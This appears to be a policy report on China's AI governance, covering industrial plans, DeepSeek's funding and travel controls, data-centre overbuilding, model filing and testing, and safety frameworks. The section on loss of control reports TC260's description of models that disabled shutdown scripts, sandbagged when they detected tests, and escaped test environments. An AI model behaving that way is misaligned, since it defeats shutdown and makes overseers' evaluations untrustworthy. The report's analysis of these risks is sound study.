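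The world total is better evidence that the ban had a real effect, because anyone can estimate it from Bitcoin's public ledger and disguising a machine's location does not change it. The total fell to 57 exahashes per second on 27 June 2021 and was back to 194, close to its level before the ban, by 21 December. Daily estimates depend partly on miners' luck that day, so comparing these two dates exaggerates the fall. Even so, miners must have switched off a large part of the world's machines.

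Many of those machines moved abroad. The American share of world mining rose from 16.8% in April 2021 to 35.4% in August, and Kazakhstan's from 8.2% to 18.1%. Kazakhstan then suffered power shortages and began cracking down on unregistered miners. The Cambridge researchers cite work suggesting that the Chinese ban made Bitcoin's environmental impact worse. Regulated firms had weakened China's energy-saving programme in a similar way, by shifting production to their affiliates.

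### Estimates up to 2026

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's location data for mining end in January 2022. Its 2025 report instead used a voluntary survey of 49 mining companies, which is unlikely to reach illegal miners.

Hashrate Index combines data from mining pools with figures on machine sales and the software that machines run (*Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026*, 2026), so its results are not directly comparable with Cambridge's. Australia News (2025) reported that the data company CryptoQuant put China's share at 15 to 20% in November 2025, when Hashrate Index had it at about 14%.

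A falling share does not necessarily mean less mining. Cambridge's figures for the United States imply a world total of about 149 exahashes in January 2021 and 188 a year later. China's April 2021 share of 46% would be about 69 exahashes of the earlier total, and its later share of 21.1% would be about 40 exahashes of the later one. By this rough estimate, the ban cut mining in China by about 40%. But *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) estimates China's mining at about 115 exahashes in mid-2026, well above the level before the ban. Newer machines make many more guesses with the same electricity, so power use has not risen in proportion.

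LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* attributes miners' return to cheap electricity and a boom in data centres in some energy-rich provinces. Miners also buy electricity that local power producers cannot otherwise sell, which probably weakens enforcement.

Philpot says that enforcement in Xinjiang has reduced hidden mining, and he estimates that total mining in China fell by 8% in the year to mid-2026. But the price of bitcoin had fallen by about half since October 2025, and miners in many countries were switching off older machines. The decline in China's mining is too small, and the estimates are too rough, to show that the authorities had become better at finding miners.

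### Visible companies and hidden work

Ant and Didi were easy to stop because officials could withhold something each company needed. Ant needed permission to list, and Didi needed app stores to carry its app. Anyone with a phone could also check whether Didi's app had been removed. Bitcoin miners were harder to stop because they needed only machines, electricity and an internet connection, and the pool that paid them could be in another country. Similarly, listed companies gave up their classes under the tutoring rules, but parents could still hire tutors privately.

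Today's leading AI developers are closer to Didi than to a hidden Bitcoin miner because they are few and well known. A government could remove their chatbots from app stores within days, but that would not stop them from training new models. The platform campaign mostly halted things that outsiders could see, such as a share sale, an app or a class, so it is weak evidence that the state could halt research inside a company and verify that it had stopped. Zhang notes that China's rules for generative AI services do not apply to models that a company uses only internally.

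The campaign also made it harder for agencies to restrain companies later. In December 2023 the games regulator published draft rules. Lawyers had already seen earlier versions, and the regulator expected little reaction. Share prices plunged, and the regulator removed the draft from its website the following month. Zhang told The Wire China that agencies now have to be "extremely cautious", because investors treat any negative signal as the possible start of another crackdown.

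## China's AI plans and the private firms that build the models

China has had a national plan for AI since 2017, but private companies build most of its leading models. The plans set goals for the industry's size and for how widely people use AI, but leave model design to the developers. Officials have much more influence over what developers depend on, such as chips, electricity, public contracts and permission to travel.

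### The 2017 plan and the "national team"

In July 2017 the State Council issued the New Generation AI Development Plan, which set goals for three dates. The plan measured the industry by annual output and separated a "core" of AI products from the related industries that use them.

| Year | Standing of Chinese AI | Core industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the most advanced countries | Above 150 billion yuan | Above 1 trillion yuan |
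| 2025 | Major breakthroughs, with some fields leading the world | Above 400 billion yuan | Above 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | The world's main centre of AI innovation | Above 1 trillion yuan | Above 10 trillion yuan |

The Carnegie Endowment describes the period that followed, up to early 2020, as one of ambitious goals, heavy investment and minimal regulation.

The output goals proved easy to meet. CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, estimated the core AI industry's output at more than 900 billion yuan in 2024, over twice the goal for 2025. That figure depends on which companies officials count as "core", and it is a poor measure of the quality of Chinese models. The goals for China's standing were closer to what leaders wanted, but the plan didn't specify how to judge whether a "major breakthrough" had occurred.

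In November 2017 the science ministry chose four companies for what became known as the national team. It assigned self-driving cars to Baidu, smart cities to Alibaba's cloud business, medical imaging to Tencent and speech to iFlytek. SenseTime joined for computer vision in 2018, and ten more companies, including Huawei, joined in 2019. The ministry expected each member to build an "open innovation platform" that smaller companies could use.

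The first five fields did not include general-purpose language models, which now dominate frontier AI. The omission was understandable. Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, only a month before the plan came out, and few people foresaw where it would lead. The ministry could only assign fields that already looked promising, and general-purpose language models were not yet a recognized field.

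### Counting adoption under "AI Plus"

In August 2025 the State Council shifted its focus from inventing AI to using it with its "AI Plus" policy, which covers six areas: science, industry, consumption, public wellbeing, government and international cooperation. The main targets are for "new-generation intelligent terminals, intelligent agents and other applications" to reach an adoption rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. Intelligent terminals are devices with AI built in, such as phones, computers and cars, and agents are programs that carry out tasks by themselves.

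News reports often shorten this to 90% of the economy using AI, which misstates the policy. The policy doesn't specify whether the rate is a share of people, companies or devices, or how often someone must use an application to count. Suppose that in one city 80% of adults own a phone with a built-in AI assistant, 40% use a chatbot every week and 10% of companies have put an agent to work. The mayor could report any of these figures. The 80% figure would also rise as people replaced their old phones, even if the mayor did nothing.

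How close China is to its target of 70% by 2027 depends on what counts toward it. The official China Internet Network Information Center counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5% of the population. By that measure, reaching 70% would mean almost doubling the number of users in two and a half years. If smart devices count, the country may already have been close.

NDRC officials described progress at a news conference in November 2026. As evidence, China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) reports that China has built more than 10,000 "advanced-level" smart factories, which use AI to inspect products, monitor production and diagnose faults. Yang Chao, a researcher at a State Council think tank, said that the main obstacles to wider use in manufacturing were factories' need for very reliable systems, the differences between their production lines and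 the cost of each installation, rather than weaknesses in the models. If he is right, a better model from DeepSeek would do little to help a provincial official meet an adoption target, so the target gives the official little reason to care about frontier research.

### What the 15th plan builds and what it explores

The 15th five-year plan mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous plan, according to Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026). Yet Chen (2026), in *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI*, finds the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers made seven of the 28 highest-scoring language models that March. The two observations are consistent because most of the plan's text on AI concerns using it or supplying the chips, data and computing power it needs. In the EUCLERA translation, the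 wording is firm for some items and tentative for others.

| Item | What the plan undertakes to do |
|---|---|
| Platform to monitor and schedule computing power | Build it |
| High-performance AI chips | Develop them |
| Datasets for energy, transport, manufacturing, education, health and finance | Build them |
| Research on interpretability, or how models reach their outputs | Deepen it |
| Ultra-large computing clusters | Conduct feasibility studies |
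| General AI | Explore "pathways towards" it |

All of these are tasks without numbers. None is among the plan's main indicators, where even the innovation targets are only anticipatory.

Analysts disagree about how seriously Beijing takes general AI, meaning systems that can do most kinds of intellectual work. Johanna Costigan writes in the DigiChina collection that the government treats it as worth pursuing without staking the future on it, and notes that the government's 2026 annual work report did not mention it. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) argues that general AI is now part of China's "operating system for modernization", citing local programmes dating back to 2020 and the AI Plus milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

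Costigan's reading fits the national documents better. The AI Plus milestones measure how widely AI applications are used, which could reach 90% without any general AI. But she overlooks a commitment to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system", which appears in a box on brain science, far from the plan's chapter on AI. This is firmer than a commitment to explore pathways, but it concerns research that imitates the brain, not the language models that companies such as DeepSeek develop.

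The plan uses its strongest language for the chips that Chinese companies cannot buy abroad. Its language is milder for AI models, which those companies already make well. The plan promises "extraordinary measures" (EUCLERA translates the phrase as "unconventional measures") for chips and other bottleneck technologies. AI appears in the next section, among frontier fields where the state will "strengthen strategic technology deployment". Some accounts make the plan sound more forceful on AI than it is. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), for example, reports a pledge of "extraordinary measures" to make China a leader in AI and quantum technology.

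### DeepSeek outside the team

DeepSeek is the best test of whether the state picked the right companies, because the state did not pick it. Liang Wenfeng founded it in Hangzhou in 2023 as an offshoot of his hedge fund, High-Flyer, which used machine learning to trade shares. High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek's research and had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips for its own use before the United States restricted their sale to China in 2022.

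In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a model that performed about as well as leading American ones. Its technical report put the cost of renting chips for the final training run at about $5.6 million, which excludes earlier experiments, salaries and hardware purchases. A month later DeepSeek released R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, and anyone could download and use it for free. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese technology site 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips and had never been money.

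By then officials had spent seven years promoting other companies. The national team had some success, since Alibaba's Qwen models are among the most widely used open models in the world. But the ministry had chosen Alibaba to work on smart cities, and the company moved into language models on its own initiative.

Public policy still helped DeepSeek indirectly. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of the researchers listed on the company's papers and found that more than half had studied and worked only in China. The state built and paid for most of the universities that trained them. Officials can provide this kind of support without knowing which company will succeed.

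The 15th five-year plan says that leading companies in state-funded research projects "will be granted greater autonomy in technology pathway determination", as well as in choosing partners and distributing funds. This suggests that officials used to make more of these choices. Ben Murphy of Georgetown University's CSET explains in the DigiChina collection that Chinese breakthroughs have come disproportionately from state universities and institutes, which often fail to turn them into products. Planners therefore want companies to take the lead, he writes, but the plan gives few details of how this will work.

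A company that pays for its own research already has this autonomy, so the promise matters less for DeepSeek than for companies that take state projects. The promise also doesn't stop officials from influencing technical choices in other ways.

### Chips, electricity and public contracts

Government pressure comes closest to the design of models in the choice of chips. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. A month earlier the newspaper had reported that officials encouraged DeepSeek, the country's best-known developer, to train its next model on Huawei's chips. The training runs kept failing, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's to run the finished model. Trying to follow the officials' advice delayed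 the new model.

Charles Sun, a fellow at Yale's School of Management, argues in the DigiChina collection that the state makes it cheapest for companies to do what it wants, rather than telling them to build specific models or adopt particular chips. The finance ministry has proposed that agencies comparing bids count domestic products at 20% below their offered price. A Chinese server offered at 1.1 million yuan would then count as 880,000 and beat a foreign one offered at 1 million. Some data centres that use Chinese AI chips have reportedly had their electricity costs cut by up to half.

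Companies responded before they were forced to. Zhipu, a developer that grew out of Tsinghua University, adapted its models to Huawei's chips because public agencies, which award large contracts, in practice expect it. Sun's description fits contracts and electricity well but understates the pressure on chip purchases. The Financial Times reported that officials gave companies instructions about those purchases.

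Companies still decide how to release their models. The plan supports open-source AI, but Chorzempa notes that companies such as Alibaba can still keep their models closed. Sun sees DeepSeek's free releases as a commercial bet that also happens to suit the government. Founders also still set research goals. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang repeatedly told investors he was still pursuing general AI, which the national plan only calls for exploring.

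### Police video and facial recognition

The most careful evidence that Chinese policy sped up AI comes from facial recognition, an earlier branch of AI in which the state was a major customer. Police agencies had far more video of people in public places than any company could gather. A company hired to analyse that video could train its software on it, then apply what it had learned to products for shops, banks or offices.

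Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2023) tested this in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*. They selected contracts between police agencies and facial recognition companies from a database of nearly three million government contracts. They could not see how much data each company received, so they estimated it from the agency's capacity to collect surveillance video. Contracts counted as data-rich if the police force had many cameras and data-poor if it had few. They then used the descriptions of the companies' registered software to sort it into products for governments and for commercial customers.

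The economists compared changes in companies' output after data-rich contracts with changes after data-poor ones. Because any government contract brings money and prestige, this isolated the effect of data better than comparing companies with and without contracts. Companies with data-rich contracts went on to develop substantially more commercial software. The increase in commercial software is the important result, because a company would naturally write more police software after the police hired it.

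The finding shows that a government can speed up a technology, and steer it, by sharing something only it has. The data drew companies towards facial recognition rather than other uses of AI. Police forces were buying surveillance software and did not need to plan this effect or even want it.

The same method probably wouldn't work as well for language models, because developers train them mainly on text and code from the internet and books, and police video adds little. The 15th plan promises datasets for energy, health and finance in an attempt to find another kind of data that only the state can supply. These datasets should help companies adapt models to particular industries, but it is much less certain that they would improve the most capable models. Nobody has yet studied them as carefully as the police contracts.

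### Governments as venture capitalists

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) compares the investments of government funds with those of private venture capital funds. Between 2000 and 2023, the government funds invested about $184 billion in some 9,600 AI companies.

Government funds spread their money over more of the country, while private funds concentrated on a few rich cities. Government funds also chose companies with weaker records at the time of investment, but those companies then grew faster than the ones private funds chose. Private funds tended to follow government funds into a company, especially when the company had a weak record and the first investment came from its home government.

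One explanation is that local officials know things about local companies that a fund manager in Beijing or Shenzhen does not. Private investors would then take a government's investment as a sign that the company was worth a closer look. This result is more favourable to the state than Branstetter and colleagues' findings on subsidies to listed companies.

Two features of the comparison make the government funds look better than they may be. A company that starts with little output can easily grow fast in percentage terms. One that goes from two software products to four has doubled its output, while one that goes from ten to fifteen has added more products but grown by only half. A local government that owns part of a company may also give it contracts, cheap land or data, and the company's growth would then reflect those favours instead of the officials' judgement in choosing it. The study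 is better evidence that public funds widened the pool of AI companies than that they found the best ones, and none of those funds had backed DeepSeek before its models became famous.

Later evidence on the funds is mixed. DiPippo and colleagues find serious weaknesses in the local model, including corruption, short-term thinking and rules that tie investments to a fund's home region. Local governments have also had less money to spend since about 2021. The central government has responded by relying more on mandates, which shift the cost of its policies to companies and banks and make it harder to measure.

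### The data-centre boom

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, local governments decided they needed AI data centres. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China says in the DigiChina collection that local governments raced to build them to meet regional targets, often without considering the power grid, the supply of renewable energy or demand for the computing power. Data centres suited the evaluation system well because officials could count chips and buildings and show them to visiting superiors.

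MIT Technology Review's *China built hundreds of AI data centers to catch the AI boom* (2025) reports that governments and companies announced more than 500 data center projects in 2023 and 2024, and that builders had finished at least 150 by the end of 2024. Two Chinese news outlets reported that as much as 80% of the new computing power was unused. The monthly rent for a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips had fallen from a peak of about 180,000 yuan to 75,000.

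The 80% figure is a rough one from industry sources, and there are no public statistics to check it against. Reuters reported in July 2025 that data centres were running at 20 to 30% of capacity, which is consistent with that figure. The fall in rents is stronger evidence, because owners do not cut prices by more than half when demand is strong.

Leading developers were short of computing power at the same time. Many of the new centres had the wrong chips, or too few in one place to train a large model. Others were in remote western provinces with cheap electricity, far from chatbot users, who want quick answers. Some investors had never run a data centre and had hoped mainly for subsidies. All of this capacity would still have counted towards a target for total computing power.

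Beijing had tried to guide the location of data centres before the boom. In 2022 it chose eight regions as national computing hubs under a programme called "East Data, West Computing", which was meant to move computing work from the crowded coast to places with spare electricity. The 15th plan goes further by calling for the "orderly development" of computing infrastructure, which Schaefer reads as the central government taking back authority over where data centres are built. The plan also promises a national platform to monitor computing power and send work to centres with spare capacity.

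Schaefer thinks this is a sensible use of state power. She argues that making better chips is now an engineering problem that officials can do little to speed up, but that they can reduce waste in the use of existing ones. According to CAICT figures she cites, Chinese organisations run about 28% of their computing on shared cloud services, compared with roughly 60% in the United States. The rest of China's computing runs in small, scattered facilities that compete with the large cloud companies for scarce chips.

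Scheduling will help some kinds of work more than others. Any centre with suitable chips can summarise a patient's file for a hospital, but a frontier training run needs its chips close together, so it cannot be split among forty half-empty centres in different provinces. Centres with different brands of chip also need different software. The national platform could therefore reduce idle capacity a good deal without giving DeepSeek or its rivals the thing they most need, which is many chips close together.

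Those companies are building their own data centres. Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) reports that DeepSeek is building a large one in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, which is one of the eight hub regions. The site fits the national programme, but Inner Mongolia's cheap power and cold winters would attract a data centre anyway.

### State money and travel permits in 2026

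DeepSeek took no outside investment until 2026 and then raised money twice within months. The first round, in the summer, left Liang in firm control. According to the financial site Eastmoney, every investor except one had to put its money into an entity that Liang held, give up its voting rights and keep its shares for five years unless the company went public earlier. The exception was the National AI Industry Investment Fund, a state fund that invested 1 billion yuan and, as Eastmoney reported in July, received about 0.28% of the company.

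The second round, in October, raised 105.5 billion yuan, or almost $16 billion. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that the investors included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. State investors, including the telecoms companies China Mobile and China Telecom and the insurer China Life, supplied about 27% of the money, up from 2% in the first round. But the largest contributors were private. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports that entities linked to Tencent and the battery maker CATL each provided about 9.6%, and that the round valued DeepSeek at about 615.5 billion yuan.

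The state's share of the company is much smaller than its share of the round. The state invested about 28.5 billion yuan (27% of 105.5 billion), which buys 4.6% of a company worth 615.5 billion. With its first-round stake, it holds a little under 5%. A tiny stake can come with a veto, as the golden shares in media companies do, but the published accounts of DeepSeek's funding mention no such right. DeepSeek also had its own reasons for raising so much. People familiar with the deal told The Information that it doubled the size of the round because Nvidia's best chips were getting more expensive and it feared that the AI boom might end.

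Travel controls affect the company more directly. Since early 2026, leading AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed official approval to travel abroad, according to a Bloomberg report of 28 September summarised by the Taiwanese site Newtalk. China had long applied such rules to managers of state-owned companies and scientists in sensitive fields. Officials have now told some founders and executives in AI and chips that their spouses and children need approval too, even for short trips. According to the report, this is not a complete ban, and it is unclear whether the same rules cover every family.

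Since 15 September 2026, a new State Council regulation has given the authorities a broader legal basis for stopping citizens from leaving China. They can now stop people who break the rules on technology exports and endanger the country's industrial or technological security. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that the terms are vague and that outsiders will learn how officials apply them only from actual cases (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

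Officials became more worried about losing talent after Meta agreed to buy Manus, the sale Beijing later vetoed. The Ukrainian site InternetUA, which also summarises the Bloomberg report, says the travel rules may push ambitious researchers to leave early in their careers, before they are important enough to need permission. The site also cites a report that the Cyberspace Administration was investigating DeepSeek and another developer, Moonshot AI, on suspicion of passing users' requests to Claude, an American model.

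These measures are mainly intended to keep knowledge in China, but they also give the state a strong hold over a few hundred people it can identify by name. An official who can refuse an engineer's holiday abroad could presumably also press him to drop a line of research, though nothing in the reports suggests that anyone has tried.

### How much policy explains

Chinese companies had come close to the frontier by 2026. As of March that year, they had made a quarter of the 28 highest-scoring language models on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and Chen ranks them second to American companies.

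An index like this leaves out any models that American laboratories have built but not released. Even so, a quarter of the places is remarkable for companies that cannot freely buy the best chips.

China also has many developers of large models. A draft survey by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, in *China's AI Policies*, counts 15 Chinese organisations and four American ones that have published an original model with at least 250 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) since the start of 2025. The count favours China because most leading American companies keep their models closed. Chinese models are getting much larger. According to Global Times, an industry analyst expected in October 2026 that most of the leading ones would reach 5 to 8 trillion parameters by 2027.

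The best-known argument that policy deserves much of the credit is *Full Stack: China's Evolving Industrial Policy for AI*, a paper by Chan, Smith and colleagues that the American research organisation RAND published in June 2025. They found that Beijing supports every layer of the industry, from chips to applications. They expected this support to speed up China's already rapid progress, particularly through research, training, subsidised computing power and the promotion of applications. *Will China's Industrial Policy Help It Win the AI Race?* (2025), a RAND newsletter on the paper, acknowledges some waste.

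Events since then fit the forecast, but they would also fit a much smaller role for policy, because China had a huge market, many good engineers and rich technology companies in any case. Nobody has found a comparison for language models like the one between police forces with many cameras and those with few. Groenewegen-Lau goes further, arguing that DeepSeek's success conceals a weakening innovation system.

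Some American companies offer a third explanation, that Chinese developers copied their models through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Jernite and colleagues reply that, by the companies' own figures, DeepSeek used their models very little. Those figures cover only the use that the companies detected, so actual use may have been higher.

The evidence for the four channels in the RAND forecast varies in strength. It is strongest for training, given where DeepSeek's researchers studied, and weakest for subsidised computing power, since so much of it stood idle while the leading developers went short. Promoting applications creates customers, but DeepSeek had caught up with leading American models before AI Plus began. Policy also slowed the developers in at least one case, when DeepSeek lost months trying to train on Huawei's chips. Officials, rather than the model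 developers, chose to bet that Chinese chips will improve enough to replace Nvidia's. If the chips do improve that much, the delay may prove worthwhile.

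## How China registers and tests AI models

Chinese officials leave the design of AI models to developers, but a company cannot offer a chatbot to the public in China until the internet regulator has accepted its filing. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed this process, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

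### From a register to a test

The system began as a simple register of recommendation algorithms, which choose the videos or products a user sees. Under rules from March 2022, companies had to report an algorithm within ten working days of launching the service if it had "public opinion properties" or a capacity for "social mobilization", meaning it could spread views or bring people together to act. Later that year the regulator extended the duty to software that generates or alters images, sound and text.

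In July 2023 the regulator and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures on generative AI services, which took effect on 15 August. Covington's *A Practitioner's Guide to China's New Generative AI Reg* (2023) calls them China's first regulation specific to these services. The stricter April draft had required every provider to pass a security assessment before launch and to use training data that was "true and accurate". Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and some government research institutes objected, according to the compliance vendor Tech Jacks Solutions. The final text limits the assessments to services that could influence public opinion, and providers need only take effective measures to improve their data.

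The Interim Measures repeated the old filing duty, but in practice the regulator added a second, much harder procedure. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous researcher Bit Wise, reconstructs that procedure from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024. Both procedures still exist, and *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes them as a "dual filing" requirement. Apps that only call a model someone else has filed can use a lighter procedure called registration.

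| Route | Who uses it | What they submit | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Public services whose algorithms could influence opinion | Description of the algorithm and its data, security self-assessment | 2 to 5 months or more |
| Generative AI filing | Providers that built or modified their own model | Self-assessment, service agreement, rules for labelling training data, blocked keywords, test questions | 3 to 6 months |
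| Registration | Apps that call a filed model | Shorter documents that rely on the model's own filing | 2 to 3 months |

The times are estimates by Tech Jacks Solutions. AppInChina, another vendor, says in *What is China's AI Algorithm Filing?* that algorithm filing typically takes up to 40 working days.

A company in Hangzhou with a new chatbot would normally file its algorithm first, which is largely a formality. It would then prepare the documents for the generative AI filing and create test accounts for Zhejiang province's cyberspace office. Testers use the accounts to question the model before launch. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, sometimes for several rounds. Bit Wise's sources disagreed about who does the testing. Some said provincial offices run their own tests, others said the offices only forward documents to Beijing, and some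 lawyers said the regulator hires outside agencies.

Scholars have also disagreed about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers who said many companies only had to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, argued that regulators had turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. The interviews support Sheehan on public chatbots. Registration also gives the regulator better evidence than the NDRC had about the Top 1,000 firms' energy savings, because officials can question the model themselves as well as read the company's report.

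### What the tests measure

The standard used for the filings lists more than 30 safety risks, according to CSET, which translated it. Some would be familiar to regulators in other countries, such as biased algorithms, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement. Others concern how a chatbot should answer questions about China's political system and history.

Each provider has to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. Under the 2024 version of the standard, the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample of those it should answer. The 5% limit prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything.

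The regulator does not publish the questions its own testers ask. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that content security, which includes political content, comes first.

Dangerous capabilities get much less attention. The standard, which ETO AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* reproduces in English, contains an instruction for providers to "pay close attention to the long-term risks" of generative AI, but no pass mark for doing so. A refusal also doesn't show what a model can do. A chatbot that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent may still be able to, and anyone who can download the model may be able to train the refusal away.

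Loss of control is harder still to test through a chat account. To learn whether a model would resist a shutdown, officials would have to give it tools and a long task and watch what it did. A state-led safety benchmark that began in 2026 is aimed at more ordinary problems, such as data leaks and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*).

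Better public evidence comes from outside the filing system. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, runs its own tests of frontier models. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold.

### How many services have passed

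| Date | Services filed | Apps registered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | – |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The first two figures come from Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025), and the 2025 figures come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

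The regulator accepted 133 filings in September and October 2026, about two a day, which is a heavy load if testers question each model for long. A lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the agency was already struggling to keep up and was considering reserving the thorough procedure for high-risk models.

The regulator publishes only the successes, so nobody outside the government can calculate a failure rate. A company that does not pass tries again. The technology site 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that about 45% of China's 305 large models had completed the process. But academic institutes had built 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to offer them to the public.

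### Labels, companions and the Cybersecurity Law

Since September 2025, services have also had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video. One label must be visible or audible, and another must be in the file's metadata. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes much of the rise in enforcement in 2026 to these rules. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that regulators punished ByteDance's video app Jianying and its image generator Jimeng AI for labelling violations. This is one of the easier AI rules to verify, because an inspector can find a missing label by opening an app.

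An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026. Its new article on AI commits the state to support research and computing infrastructure and to strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article does not specifically require developers to test their models.

New rules on AI companions, chatbots that simulate a friend or partner, are more specific. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the rules ban virtual partners for minors and require parental consent for children under 14. A provider must carry out a security assessment when it launches the service, makes a major technical change, or reaches 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users, according to the University of Cologne's *Regulation of AI*. The duty continues after launch, but depends on how many people use the service rather than how capable the model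 is.

The 15th five-year plan calls for managing AI risks throughout a model's life. In November 2026, officials described plans for legislation and for safety standards covering models from development to deployment. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) found no timetable for either.

### Loss of control in official guidance

Chinese guidance on frontier risks goes much further than the tests. A national standards committee, TC260, has issued an AI Safety Governance Framework every year since 2024. Version 2.0, from 2025, set out more than 30 measures for research, deployment, operation and use, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. For example, the framework advised developers to keep a way to restore an earlier version of a model.

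TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, released on 14 September 2026, describes reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately did worse when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. It also warns that AI may be starting to improve itself faster than people can predict or control. If models can recognise a test and hide what they can do, the regulator's examinations become less reliable too.

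The framework is not law. In a television interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng called it a yardstick that regulators can use to judge companies. The framework describes promoting innovation as the "first priority", and its guidelines for model research set no limit on training.

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published its own risk policy, which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) explains how the company sorts its unreleased models in each area.

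| Tier | Capability | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight models | Pass a safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above those models, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval and written evidence of a sufficient safety margin |

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Because the tiers compare a model with others already available, the same model can move down a tier when a rival releases something stronger. This makes sense if the danger is already public, but it also means that the threshold for each tier rises as competitors release stronger models. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's departments. The company may invite outside experts if it sees a need, but no outsider has to confirm the tier.

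### Where the duties begin

The Interim Measures apply only to services offered to the public in China. AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* says that models for internal research or for a company's own employees are generally exempt from filing.

| What the company does | Must it file under the generative AI measures? |
|---|---|
| Trains a model | No |
| Lets only its own staff use the model | Generally no |
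| Sells it to a closed group of businesses | Depends on the case |
| Offers it to the public in China | Yes, if it could influence public opinion |
| Offers it only to customers abroad | No |

Open-weight releases do not fit this scheme well, because a file that people download is not a service. Most developers that publish weights also run a public chatbot, so the regulator still sees some version of the model. But the regulator has less control after release, since a user abroad can remove the safeguards it tested. Officials have not treated the open release of leading Chinese models as an unacceptable risk, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that Beijing may introduce different rules for different levels of risk.

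Export controls may soon close part of this gap. On 16 October 2026 the government proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers models deployed overseas but not foreign customers' online access to models. The draft would also ban exports of the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

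Six days later, an account linked to state television said that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad, as *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports. The controls are meant to stop valuable technology from leaving China, so whether a model qualifies for export does not show whether it is dangerous.

Ethics review is the main duty that can begin during research. Since December 2023, organisations doing sensitive research have needed an ethics committee to approve it, and some AI projects also need a second review by outside experts. Officials are now organising AI ethics reviews in several cities, according to Xinhua's *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading* (2026). However, the developer's own committee, or one it hires, makes the first decision.

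### A gate at the point of launch

Chinese officials question a chatbot before the public can use it and can keep it offline for months. Admirers of the system can point to these powers, which few other governments have. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) makes this case in its title, where "Mythos" refers to a powerful model from the American company Anthropic. Jernite and colleagues contrast China's habit of setting rules in advance with American reliance on lawsuits after harm has occurred.

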